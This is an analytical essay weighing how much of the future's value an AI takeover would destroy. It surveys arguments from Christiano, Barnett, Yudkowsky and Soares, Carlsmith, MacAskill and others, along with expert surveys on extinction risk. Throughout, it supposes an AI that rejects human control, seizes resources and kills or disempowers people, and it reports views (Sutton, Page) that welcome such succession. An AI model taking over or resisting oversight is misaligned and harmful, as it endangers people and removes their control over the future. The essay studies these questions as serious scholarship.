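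Someone who values resources linearly should care less about whether the AI spares humans than about how much it shares with them. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that an AI's motive to keep humans alive would be worth more than a thousandth of its resources. If it handed over a thousandth, humans would have ten million trillion times the resources of a single solar system, but by that standard 99.9% of the value would still be lost. An AI that mainly wants us to survive could achieve that with a billionth of its resources and keep the rest. The AI that loses a point for each person it kills behaves this way. In that example, it gains ten points by giving humans a star and 1,000 by using the star itself, so it would never give us a second one.

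For people now alive, half of humanity dying would be the worst disaster in history, whatever happened to the rest of the universe. Christiano says that a chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares has thought less about the odds because he cares mainly about what becomes of the universe. He considers it a minor detail whether some humans are kept alive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo if the rest is lost. The commenter who suggested the police officers objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that it would be deceptive to frighten them with near-certain death if humanity was more likely to get a small share of the future. Soares answered that he does expect people to die, and that most people would find on reflection that they cared about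 more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

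## Whether an AI civilisation could itself be valuable

Even an AI that spared the Earth would keep nearly all the other galaxies, so on a linear standard the loss depends on what it does with them. If it fills them with conscious beings whose lives go well, someone who judges futures impartially might mourn any people it killed and still think most of the future's value had survived.

### The case for welcoming successors

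Several prominent technologists have argued that the replacement of humans by machines need not be a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children", the title of his 1988 book. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people should be proud of "this great transition in the universe". He describes a universe that went from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and now to minds that living things design. People have always had intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they make. This describes present AI poorly, since developers often can't explain what their models have learned. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to celebrate such minds as our offspring or be horrified by them.

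Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that we should let the best minds win. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports this and describes such views as niche but held by influential people. At Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital beings, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

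Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable. He argues that nobody governs the whole world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Even if all of this is true, it shows only who will end up in charge, and Sutton accepts that the result could be good or bad. Page's hope that the best minds will win has a similar gap, since winning a contest for resources shows only that a mind is good at getting them.

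Patel objected that calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle how we should feel about them. The Nazis were human, he pointed out, and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that any change should be voluntary, which a hostile takeover would not be. But *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Sutton asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, given that we succeeded earlier species ourselves.

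### Mattering and wanting good things

AIs could be moral patients, in which case mistreating them would be wrong, but it doesn't follow that the universe would go well if they got what they wanted. A cruel dictator is a moral patient too, and torturing him would be wrong, but his plans for the country are still bad. People who sympathise with AIs can easily overlook this distinction.

Paul Christiano drew this distinction in 2018, and argued that what an AI wants matters far more to the distant future than whether it has experiences. He suspects that people who trust AIs to do worthwhile things are thinking of them as children, but he finds it just as realistic to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies maximising profit, or some distorted version of it, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. Developers will also be able to make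 AIs that seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo could then appear more human than we do, and anyone who doubted that it should inherit the universe would seem monstrous. Christiano also recognises the opposite danger of mistreating AIs that deserve sympathy, since humans have often been terrible to creatures that deserved it.

Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. He guessed at the time that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them, but he thought further reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%.

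### A civilisation that evolved in a simulation

Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs could be good successors, and illustrates this with a plan he considers wildly impractical. Engineers simulate an Earth and let life evolve there until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand control to them. These beings would run on computers, and nobody would have given them human goals, but they would have come about much as we did. Christiano doubts that a difference such as the simulation's planets being 10% smaller than real ones would make their lives worth less.

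If every civilisation did this to avoid a 10% risk of extinction, they would in effect swap worlds, and all would be safer. But a selfish civilisation could keep its own world and accept another from a more generous one. Christiano's engineers would therefore test whether the simulated beings would make the same offer to others, and release them only if they would. If one civilisation in ten passed, the engineers would need about ten attempts to find one that did. The engineers would also have a selfish reason to be generous, because they might themselves be living in a simulation whose makers were testing them.

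One reader replied that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. The beings might also realise they were being tested and pretend to be generous.

Other readers made the more basic objection that such a civilisation would in effect be aligned. We would trust it with the universe only because we expected it to care about roughly what we do. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. By his definition, an assistant can be aligned and still buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. A wise and kind alien pursuing its own plans is not aligned in this sense. But the aliens are not misaligned in the broader sense, because the engineers would endorse their goals on reflection. Christiano's example therefore shows that a good successor could be very unlike us, but gives little reason to expect one from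 a failed attempt at alignment.

He doesn't recommend taking the chance. People with an aligned AI could spend centuries deciding which other minds should inherit the galaxies, but people who had handed control to an unaligned AI could not take it back.

### The argument that unaligned AIs would create as much welfare

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that, for the kinds of AI people might actually build, total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones, though he thinks alignment is clearly good for people now alive. If he is right, even a takeover by AIs with no interest in human goals might reduce total welfare only a little.

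Barnett argues that unaligned AIs could be conscious, since a conscious being can have goals that look pointless to others. A person can get satisfaction from a luxury watch, and an AI might get it from a paperclip. Many people think octopuses are conscious, though the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each line, it is probably not very rare. Several theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information rather than by what it is made of. According to *global workspace theory*, for example, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many of the mind's specialised parts at once. Engineers could build AIs that work this way.

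A critic might still put the chance that unaligned AIs are conscious at 70%, compared with 100% for humans. Barnett replies that AIs might be more conscious than we are, but they might also be less conscious, so this reply does not help much. He hardly needs it, though, because a 70% chance of consciousness would by itself reduce the expected value by only 30%, and the disputed claim is that nearly all the value would be lost.

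Aligned AIs might also be more likely to create happy beings on purpose, because some of the humans they serve would want them to. Barnett doubts this, since few humans are total utilitarians. AIs trained on human writing would share many of our moral concepts, and if they were conscious, some might care about consciousness at least as much as we do.

### What Barnett's critics said

One reader thought Barnett's evidence about octopuses would not persuade people who expect AI to be purely an optimiser. These people think humans succeed because they are good at achieving goals, while joy, curiosity and friendship are among the goals they pursue. Consciousness may have evolved twice in animals without being part of what makes a mind effective.

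Greenblatt objected that Barnett was looking for value in minds that exist to do a job, which will probably contain far less welfare than minds designed to have wonderful lives. Suppose working AIs use half of all computing power and get a hundredth as much welfare from each unit of it as minds designed for welfare would. Even if every worker is content, total welfare is only 0.5% of what was possible, so on a linear standard 99.5% of the value would be lost.

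Barnett replied that welfare counts the same whatever the motive behind it, so an intensely good experience that an AI gives itself for selfish reasons is worth as much as one it gives to somebody else. That is true, but Greenblatt expects current training methods to produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world, not good experiences for themselves. He also points out that selfish beings have no reason to create many others, so their pleasures might use only a small share of a galaxy's resources.

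Another critic imagined a simple model with a million possible values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including the wish to create as much welfare as possible. If an aligned AI weights humanity's values equally, this wish gets a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million would, on average, give it a millionth. Alignment then makes a thousandfold difference to anyone who wants to maximise welfare, even though few humans share that wish.

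But the values of an AI trained on human writing would not be a random selection. If half of them came from humanity's thousand values and the rest were random, the wish to create welfare would get about 1/2,000 of the total weight on average, and alignment would only double that. The disagreement is therefore largely about how training shapes an AI's values. Barnett's case is much stronger if misaligned AIs mostly have human-like faults than if the AIs that take over mostly have alien goals.

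Working AIs might also have bad lives. The reader who raised the point about octopuses expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. Pain might be too crude a tool for a highly intelligent mind, but fear and stress could still be useful. Another reader, commenting on Christiano's essay, suggested that a superintelligence might build vast numbers of lesser agents that suffer, if making them suffer took fewer resources than other ways of controlling them. An AI indifferent to welfare would have no reason to choose a kinder method that took more resources.

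### Whether efficient minds would be conscious

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that conscious AIs would matter, and think they would deserve rights. They disagree with him about whether a superintelligence would be conscious or would create conscious beings. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another supplement to their book, they argue that planning and feeling are separate processes. The muscles that produce a sneeze could contract without anyone feeling the sneeze. A robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. Similarly, Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything.

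Their most general example is AIXI, a one-line equation that describes an ideal reasoner. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nothing in the equation refers to awareness. But AIXI would need infinite computing power, and a mind with limited power may need shortcuts that AIXI doesn't, one of which could be consciousness. Another complication, raised in a footnote in the supplement, is that some of AIXI's hypotheses would be detailed enough to contain conscious observers, although those observers would not make its decisions.

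Yudkowsky and Soares accept that consciousness might be useful to humans, perhaps by helping us reflect on our own thoughts, and that an AI trained to predict people might acquire some of the mechanisms behind it. But they expect a superintelligence to find more efficient ways to get the same benefits, much as engineers built aircraft without copying most of a bird's anatomy. Unless the AI valued consciousness for its own sake, it might then remove those mechanisms from itself.

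*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or able to pursue goals robustly, and that companies should start assessing them for signs of both. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's systems are probably not conscious, though they say they grow less certain every year. Even proof that a current model was conscious would not show whether its successors would stay conscious after redesigning themselves many times.

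Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents built on language models can have well-being without being conscious. That would help Barnett's case, because it would then matter whether AIs got what they wanted, even if they experienced nothing. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their arguments don't establish this, and that their view has more counterintuitive implications than the one they reject. One difficulty is that if getting what one wants is good even without experience, an unconscious machine that wanted paperclips would be doing very well in a universe full of them, and few people would find that consoling.

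### Whether value could appear by accident

*Losing the Future* argues that a feature of minds will be common in the distant future mainly if something wants it to be. Happiness is a by-product of many human activities, but an AI indifferent to happiness would have no reason to keep a process that produced it if a more efficient process did not produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore picture a future in which machines enclose stars to collect all their light and no one anywhere feels happiness.

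Christiano made a similar point in reply to a reader. If an AI wants the galaxies to contain some kind of object that happens to be conscious, he still expects little of value to result, because nobody is trying to make those objects' experiences good.

Natural selection gave humans the capacity for joy without anyone intending it, which shows that value can appear by accident. But selection could only make small changes to existing animals, so it could not replace joy with an entirely different mechanism. A superintelligence could redesign its workers from scratch, so the human example offers less reassurance that value would survive billions of years of deliberate redesign.

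An AI might want conscious beings to exist. *Losing the Future* gives "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance still that it would care about happy experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would not be shocked if it did. They find it easier to imagine an AI coming to value pleasure than humour, because pleasure may be a simple solution to a problem that many kinds of mind face. These are guesses, but they allow a greater chance of a valuable AI civilisation than one might expect from people so sure that superintelligence would kill us.

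Complex values would not be enough to make an AI civilisation valuable either. In a story by Soares, an engineer is relieved to think that an AI's values will be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances and never say the same thing twice. The shows satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, but the puppets feel nothing and there is no audience. Barnett hopes that AIs will share our concepts, but an AI trained on human writing might learn to want things that look like human life without wanting anyone to be living it.

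People who want the universe to contain many kinds of mind have a good reason not to hand it to AIs, so refusing doesn't imply the bias towards humans that Page calls speciesism. Most possible minds don't value the flourishing of minds unlike themselves, and a superintelligence without that value would use every galaxy for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the problem that a tolerant society may not survive if it gives power to the intolerant. They would like humanity to create strange new minds one day, possibly including some that care nothing for variety, but not to give any such mind absolute power.

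Besides harming humans, an expanding AI could destroy young alien civilisations or take over planets where life would later have evolved. One of Christiano's readers concluded that if valuable alien life could exist within our reach, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans.

### Multiplying the chances

For an AI civilisation to replace most of the lost welfare, its minds must be conscious, their lives must be good, and there must be enough of them to use a large share of the reachable universe well. The probabilities of these three conditions multiply, as do those of the steps in the argument from moral realism.

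Someone who also cares about variety, relationships and truth needs more from an AI civilisation. AIs might fill the galaxies with minds that each spend their whole lives among simulated friends who feel nothing. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit describes two theories that differ on such cases. On both, a life goes better when the person's wishes about it come true. The first counts only wishes about what the person can detect by introspection, so someone who wants not to be deceived loses nothing if the deception is perfect. On the second, the deception makes the person's life worse even if they never find out. The cosmopolitan can also count the lack of real friendship as a loss even if the minds never wanted real friends.

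The table compares a pessimist with an optimist. The inputs are invented, but the pessimist's are loosely based on the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, and the optimist's on those of Barnett.

| Condition | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's minds are conscious | 40% | 80% |
| Their lives are good | 50% | 70% |
| They are numerous enough | 15% | 70% |
| **Chance of success by welfare alone** | **3%** | **39%** |
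| Their lives are varied | 40% | 70% |
| They have real relationships | 50% | 80% |
| They are not deceived about their lives | 70% | 90% |
| **Chance of success if all of these are required** | **0.4%** | **20%** |

The richer standard cuts the optimist's result by half and the pessimist's by about six-sevenths. The cuts would be smaller if variety, relationships and truth were not essential. If lacking each one only halved the value of a life, and the three were independent, the pessimist would expect about 1.3% of the value and the optimist about 28%.

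The two people disagree most about how many conscious AIs there would be. If the pessimist were certain that AI minds would be conscious, the welfare result would rise from 3% to only 7.5%, whereas accepting the optimist's 70% chance that there would be many of them would raise it to 14%. The pessimist gives a low figure for this chance because it is hard to see why an AI that didn't care about conscious beings would make so many of them. Learning what AIs want could therefore matter more here than learning whether they are conscious.

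These results are too generous because they treat every failure as worth nothing, when conscious minds might have bad lives. If miserable minds would be as numerous as happy ones, and their lives as bad as the happy ones' were good, the optimist must subtract 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17 percentage points. That leaves an expected value of about 22%, counting welfare alone. The pessimist, who thinks good and bad lives equally likely, must subtract 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 3 points, which leaves zero. If suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, the pessimist should expect the AI civilisation to be worse than an empty universe.

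## Whether a future run by humans would be much better

The value lost in a takeover depends on what humans would otherwise have made of the universe, which might be far from the best attainable future.

MacAskill notes that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Calling this bad in the long run means judging that civilisation to be worse than ours. He suspects most readers will agree that it would be worse. But he sees no good reason to be confident of that while refusing to say whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

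### Whether our descendants would keep our values

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to our descendants as much as to AI. He finds two claims at the centre of their book. One is that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want once it has more power. The other is that joyful or otherwise valuable minds are rare, so no particular process is likely to produce them. Our descendants will also change, through natural selection and culture, so by the same reasoning they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves.

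Some people answered that AIs would change faster than humans. Hanson expects human culture to change quickly too, and doubts that calendar time matters more than how much the beings experience. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable. He doesn't believe that our descendants are doomed. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and that we can predict at least something about what a mind will want later from its training.

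A comment under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, apparently by one of the book's authors, compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to a good engine's blueprint will ruin it, but an engineer who understands the engine can improve it. Likewise, beings who love fun could preserve it by deliberately making other beings who love fun. A reply asks whether such informed changes would be any easier to make in human descendants than in AIs.

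The engine comparison shows that change need not destroy value, but it supports the case for a human-run future only if people direct the change. People campaigned deliberately against slavery, but much cultural change happens without anyone directing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of family size. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion people would now live in the United States. No one planned the decline, but a total utilitarian might consider the absence of those additional people an enormous loss.

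Even slow drift could matter over very long periods. If unsteered change destroyed 1% of the remaining value each century, and nobody ever recovered any, 37% would remain after ten thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰) and almost nothing after a hundred thousand. But new technology might stop the drift, which would preserve bad values as effectively as good ones. MacAskill expects such technology to give people far more control over the future, because rulers might no longer die, AIs could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely, and people could choose the next generation's values.

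Humans at least start with minds that feel joy and care about one another, while a superintelligence might never have had either capacity. Unless joy is common among minds, Hanson's objection is mainly a reason to expect less of a future run by humans, and it does little to raise what we should expect of one run by an AI.

### Whether humans would ruin the future for each other

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what follows for humans if value is fragile, meaning that small differences in values are ruinous. Suppose a person became superintelligent, resolved every conflict among their values, and rearranged the galaxies to match. If value is fragile, someone else might find the result as worthless as galaxies full of paperclips. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the kinds of futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruin, such as one that repeated a single perfect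 experience or one in which everybody lived in a pleasant simulation.

Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the lines run to opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but the systems diverge when taken to extremes. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism would then fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

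Humans share bodies, genes, a type of brain and much of their upbringing. Carlsmith accepts this but asks how much similarity is enough. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but they want very different futures. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss because they want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty universe because they want only to reduce suffering.

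He also questions Soares's argument that an AI's values will go astray because its mind will be a tangle of drives, and small details will determine how it sorts them out. Human minds are tangled too, and if there are no moral truths, nothing in the world corrects values that drift during reflection in the way that failed predictions correct false beliefs about physics.

Shared biology partly answers this worry. Nearly everyone wants there to be conscious people who care about each other, so few humans would design a future that lacked something essential to its value. They would more often disagree about how much weight to give the same goods. A future designed by one human would therefore probably be much better than one full of paperclips, but it could still fall far short of the best possible future by anyone else's standards. Carlsmith also thinks a great many humans would create a future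 far better than paperclips. He rejects the most extreme version of the worry, that you couldn't trust even yourself with the future after reading a book or falling in love.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone as dictator of the universe. People with different values already live together, partly because laws and rival powers stop any of them from gaining total control. One of his readers argued that if sharing the world with beings unlike us were bad for us, population growth would be too. Yet the reader doubted that his life would be better in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. This is a good argument about AIs that live under the same laws as we do, but a takeover would remove the protection of those laws. Even if no single human deserves to rule, humans in general might deserve more trust than an AI.

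### Why the best futures are a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a nearly best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew might succeed because the island is large and close, because they navigate well, or because they send several boats and only some need to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the island is small and far away, meaning that few possible futures are nearly best and that we are unlikely to reach one without aiming for it.

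They call a moral view *fussy* if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts a wide range. To test a view, they ask how likely humanity would be to achieve at least half of the best feasible value if it survived but nobody tried harder than today to bring about the best outcome. A view is fussy if the chance is very low on that view, for example below 1%.

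One reason to expect a low figure is that value may be a product of several factors. In their simple model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, and its value is the scores multiplied together. The average score on each factor is a half, but the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, roughly fifteen times the average.

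On views that count value linearly, a future must use most of the available galaxies to achieve most of the possible value. It must also use them in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses of matter may be far better than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. MacAskill and Moorhouse think he was probably exaggerating, but in one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might have experiences far better than any of these.

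People could lose most of the future's value without noticing. If only total welfare matters, the best future might contain vast numbers of people with modestly good lives, and a small population of very happy people would fall far short of it. On a *critical-level* view, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, so the same vast population could be worse than no population at all. In either case, the inhabitants might be glad to be alive and see nothing wrong.

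Humans could fall short of the best feasible future and still create a wonderful one. A world with only a hundredth of that future's value might have no war, poverty or disease.

### Whether people would aim at it after reflection

A rare outcome isn't necessarily hard to reach if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers wanted to build them. Superintelligent advisers could help people find the best future by correcting errors of fact and reasoning, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement.

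MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough, because people might not act on the advice. Someone about to buy their partner a birthday present might suspect that years of moral reflection would persuade them to spend the money on a stranger, but they would probably buy the present anyway. If moral realism is true, the correct moral view might strike most people as very strange, and they could refuse to follow it or avoid learning about it.

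If there are no moral truths, people have less reason to converge. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people "picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack". Reflection could even change people so much that they no longer want others to get what they want.

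Great wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. So far, this effect has been limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit. A person could want to collect galaxies, or to have more shrines to themselves than a rival has.

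### What trade between value systems could achieve

Perhaps only a minority need to aim at the best future, if they can make deals with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, free society and don't care about distant galaxies, while a few want as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even though the minority began with little power. Two groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

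MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely way for humans to reach a future at least half as good as the best possible one. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for their own purposes. Two devout people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Trade could also go badly wrong if people made threats. Someone who didn't care about animals might threaten to torture them unless people who did care handed over their resources. Suppose people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and everything else went perfectly. If bad things counted as much as equally large good ones, the future would still be worth 98% of the best (99 − 1). But if bad things counted a hundred times as much, the total would be slightly negative (99 − 100).

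Good deals are more likely in a future where many human groups hold power than in one ruled by an indifferent superintelligence, because at least some of those groups might care about the right things. After a takeover, humans would have little to trade with. Even among human groups, trade helps only if power is spread widely enough that those who care about the right things have some of it.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis. The estimate is an average over possible futures, so it could combine a small chance of a superb future with a large chance of a mediocre one. It is a personal judgement that nobody has a way to test.

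### If a small group of humans took over

If humans keep control of the future, that control could belong to one person. A general or the head of a company might use obedient AIs to seize the world, and stopping a misaligned AI would then have left a human dictator in charge.

There are reasons to prefer the AI to a human ruler. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs for honesty and kindness and can monitor them much more closely. People willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would not value suffering for its own sake. A human ruler might also mishandle threats or other dangerous negotiations, though a sensible one could let an AI adviser deal with them.

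Only an AI whose training had failed would take over, so it would not be a typical AI. Dictators are not typical humans either, but we know much more about the range of things humans want. Even among unpleasant people, most enjoy friendship, games and love, whereas an AI might want something with no value. Developers are also likely to train AIs more and more on tasks that a program can grade. This training might make an AI want tidy code and projects finished on time, and a universe devoted to those goals would be nearly worthless.

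Each of these points has an answer. A takeover shows that an AI didn't accept human control, but the AI might still have learned to care about people. Dictators are often cruel because cruelty helps them gain or keep power, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less need to be cruel.

A human dictator seems more likely than a misaligned AI to leave something worth having, and also more likely to create deliberate misery. A small chance of misery can outweigh the rest. Suppose a dictator's future would be worth 5% of the best attainable one, except for a one-in-twenty chance that it would be as bad as the best is good. Its expected value is

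0.95 × 5% − 0.05 × 100% = −0.25%,

slightly worse than an empty universe. If the chance of the terrible outcome were one in a hundred, the expected value would be about 4%. Neither figure is close to what people might achieve through trade if power were shared, so a takeover by an AI would cost much less if the alternative was a human dictator.

### What a takeover would cost

The table shows how much value a takeover would destroy for three human futures and two AI futures, on a scale where extinction is worth 0% and the best attainable future is worth 100%. The second figure in each cell is that loss as a share of the human future's value.

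| Worth of the human future | Cost if the AI's future is worth 0% | Cost if the AI's future is worth 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points (all of it) | 5 points (half of it) |
| 50% | 50 points (all of it) | 45 points (90% of it) |
| 90% | 90 points (all of it) | 85 points (94% of it) |

If the AI's future is worthless, a takeover destroys everything humans would have achieved. But it destroys most of the attainable value only if humans would have achieved most of it. MacAskill estimates that they would achieve 5–10%, in which case a takeover destroys at most a tenth of the attainable value. If humans would achieve only 5% and the AI's future was also worth 5%, nothing would be lost. Even a tenth of the attainable value is enormous, though. If value scales linearly with resources, it equals perfect use of a tenth of the galaxies humans could settle.

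A low estimate of the value of a future run by humans also changes what is worth working on. MacAskill considers a case with an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, AI takeover and similar disasters, followed by a future worth 10% of what it could be. Eliminating the 20% risk would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, since 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

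The estimates for human-run and AI-run futures are linked because both depend on how widely reflection would lead to the same values. If even humans would reach different values, both futures are likely to score low. If a large share of humans, aliens and AIs would reach the same good values, both could score high. The gap would be largest if humans converged on values that AIs did not share. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a common opinion but think it less plausible than the other two, because the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them all to such specific values. Even if many AIs would come to share good values, the one that took over might not.

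A takeover could also destroy more value than extinction from another cause. If a pandemic killed every human, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at around 50%. If both chances are one half, there is a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If their future would be as good as ours on average, the expected loss from the pandemic would be only a quarter of the value of the human future. An AI that maximised paperclips would probably keep those successors out too, so its takeover would destroy all of that value.

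## Whether the fear comes from ignorance

Many people who hear that an AI takeover would destroy most of the future's value suspect that the worry is fear of the unknown. Some mean that people who fear AI know little about it. Others mean that people distrust AI because it is strange, as they have often distrusted foreigners. A more philosophical critic might mean that the argument is faulty, because it starts from not knowing what an AI would want and concludes confidently that it would want something terrible.

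A fault in the argument would count directly against its conclusion, but how much its supporters know and how they feel about strangers matter only where we rely on their judgement. We sometimes do, because many estimates of what an AI would do after a takeover are guesses.

### Whether people who know more worry less

If ignorance caused the fear, the people who build AI should feel little of it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They offered $50 for a reply and described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to answer (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version of the paper). About 15% replied, or 2,778 people.

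Some of the researchers surveyed estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, senior researchers were about as worried as junior ones.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about a danger because it already worries them. On the broader question of extremely bad outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5%. So thinking more about the subject doesn't seem to reduce the worry, and it may not increase it.

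When the same researchers were asked where concerns about future AI risks come from, 55% of the 671 who answered thought these concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is consistent with their own estimates, since a researcher can think that much of the public's fear is misinformed and still give extinction a 5% chance.

In 2022 a forecasting tournament compared specialists with *superforecasters*, generalists who have predicted events unusually well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The table gives the medians from the tournament and the survey of AI researchers.

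| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
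| Nuclear and biological specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |

The tournament's figures leave out disempowerment, so they should be lower than the survey's. Within the tournament, AI specialists were only slightly more worried about AI than specialists in nuclear war and disease. This suggests that knowing about AI made little difference, and that people who study disasters for a living expect more of them. They may also have chosen that work because they already expected disasters. Individual estimates varied far more than the medians show. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* notes that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates ran from under one in a million to 37%.

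Karger and colleagues found that participants who strongly believed in AI risk were ignorant in one respect, because they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

### Whether the calm have heard the arguments

Someone can know a great deal about AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Among the respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The difference was clearer for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise AIs more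 capable than themselves. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking the risks seriously was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would be expected to know the field's vocabulary and share its worries whether or not those worries are justified. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

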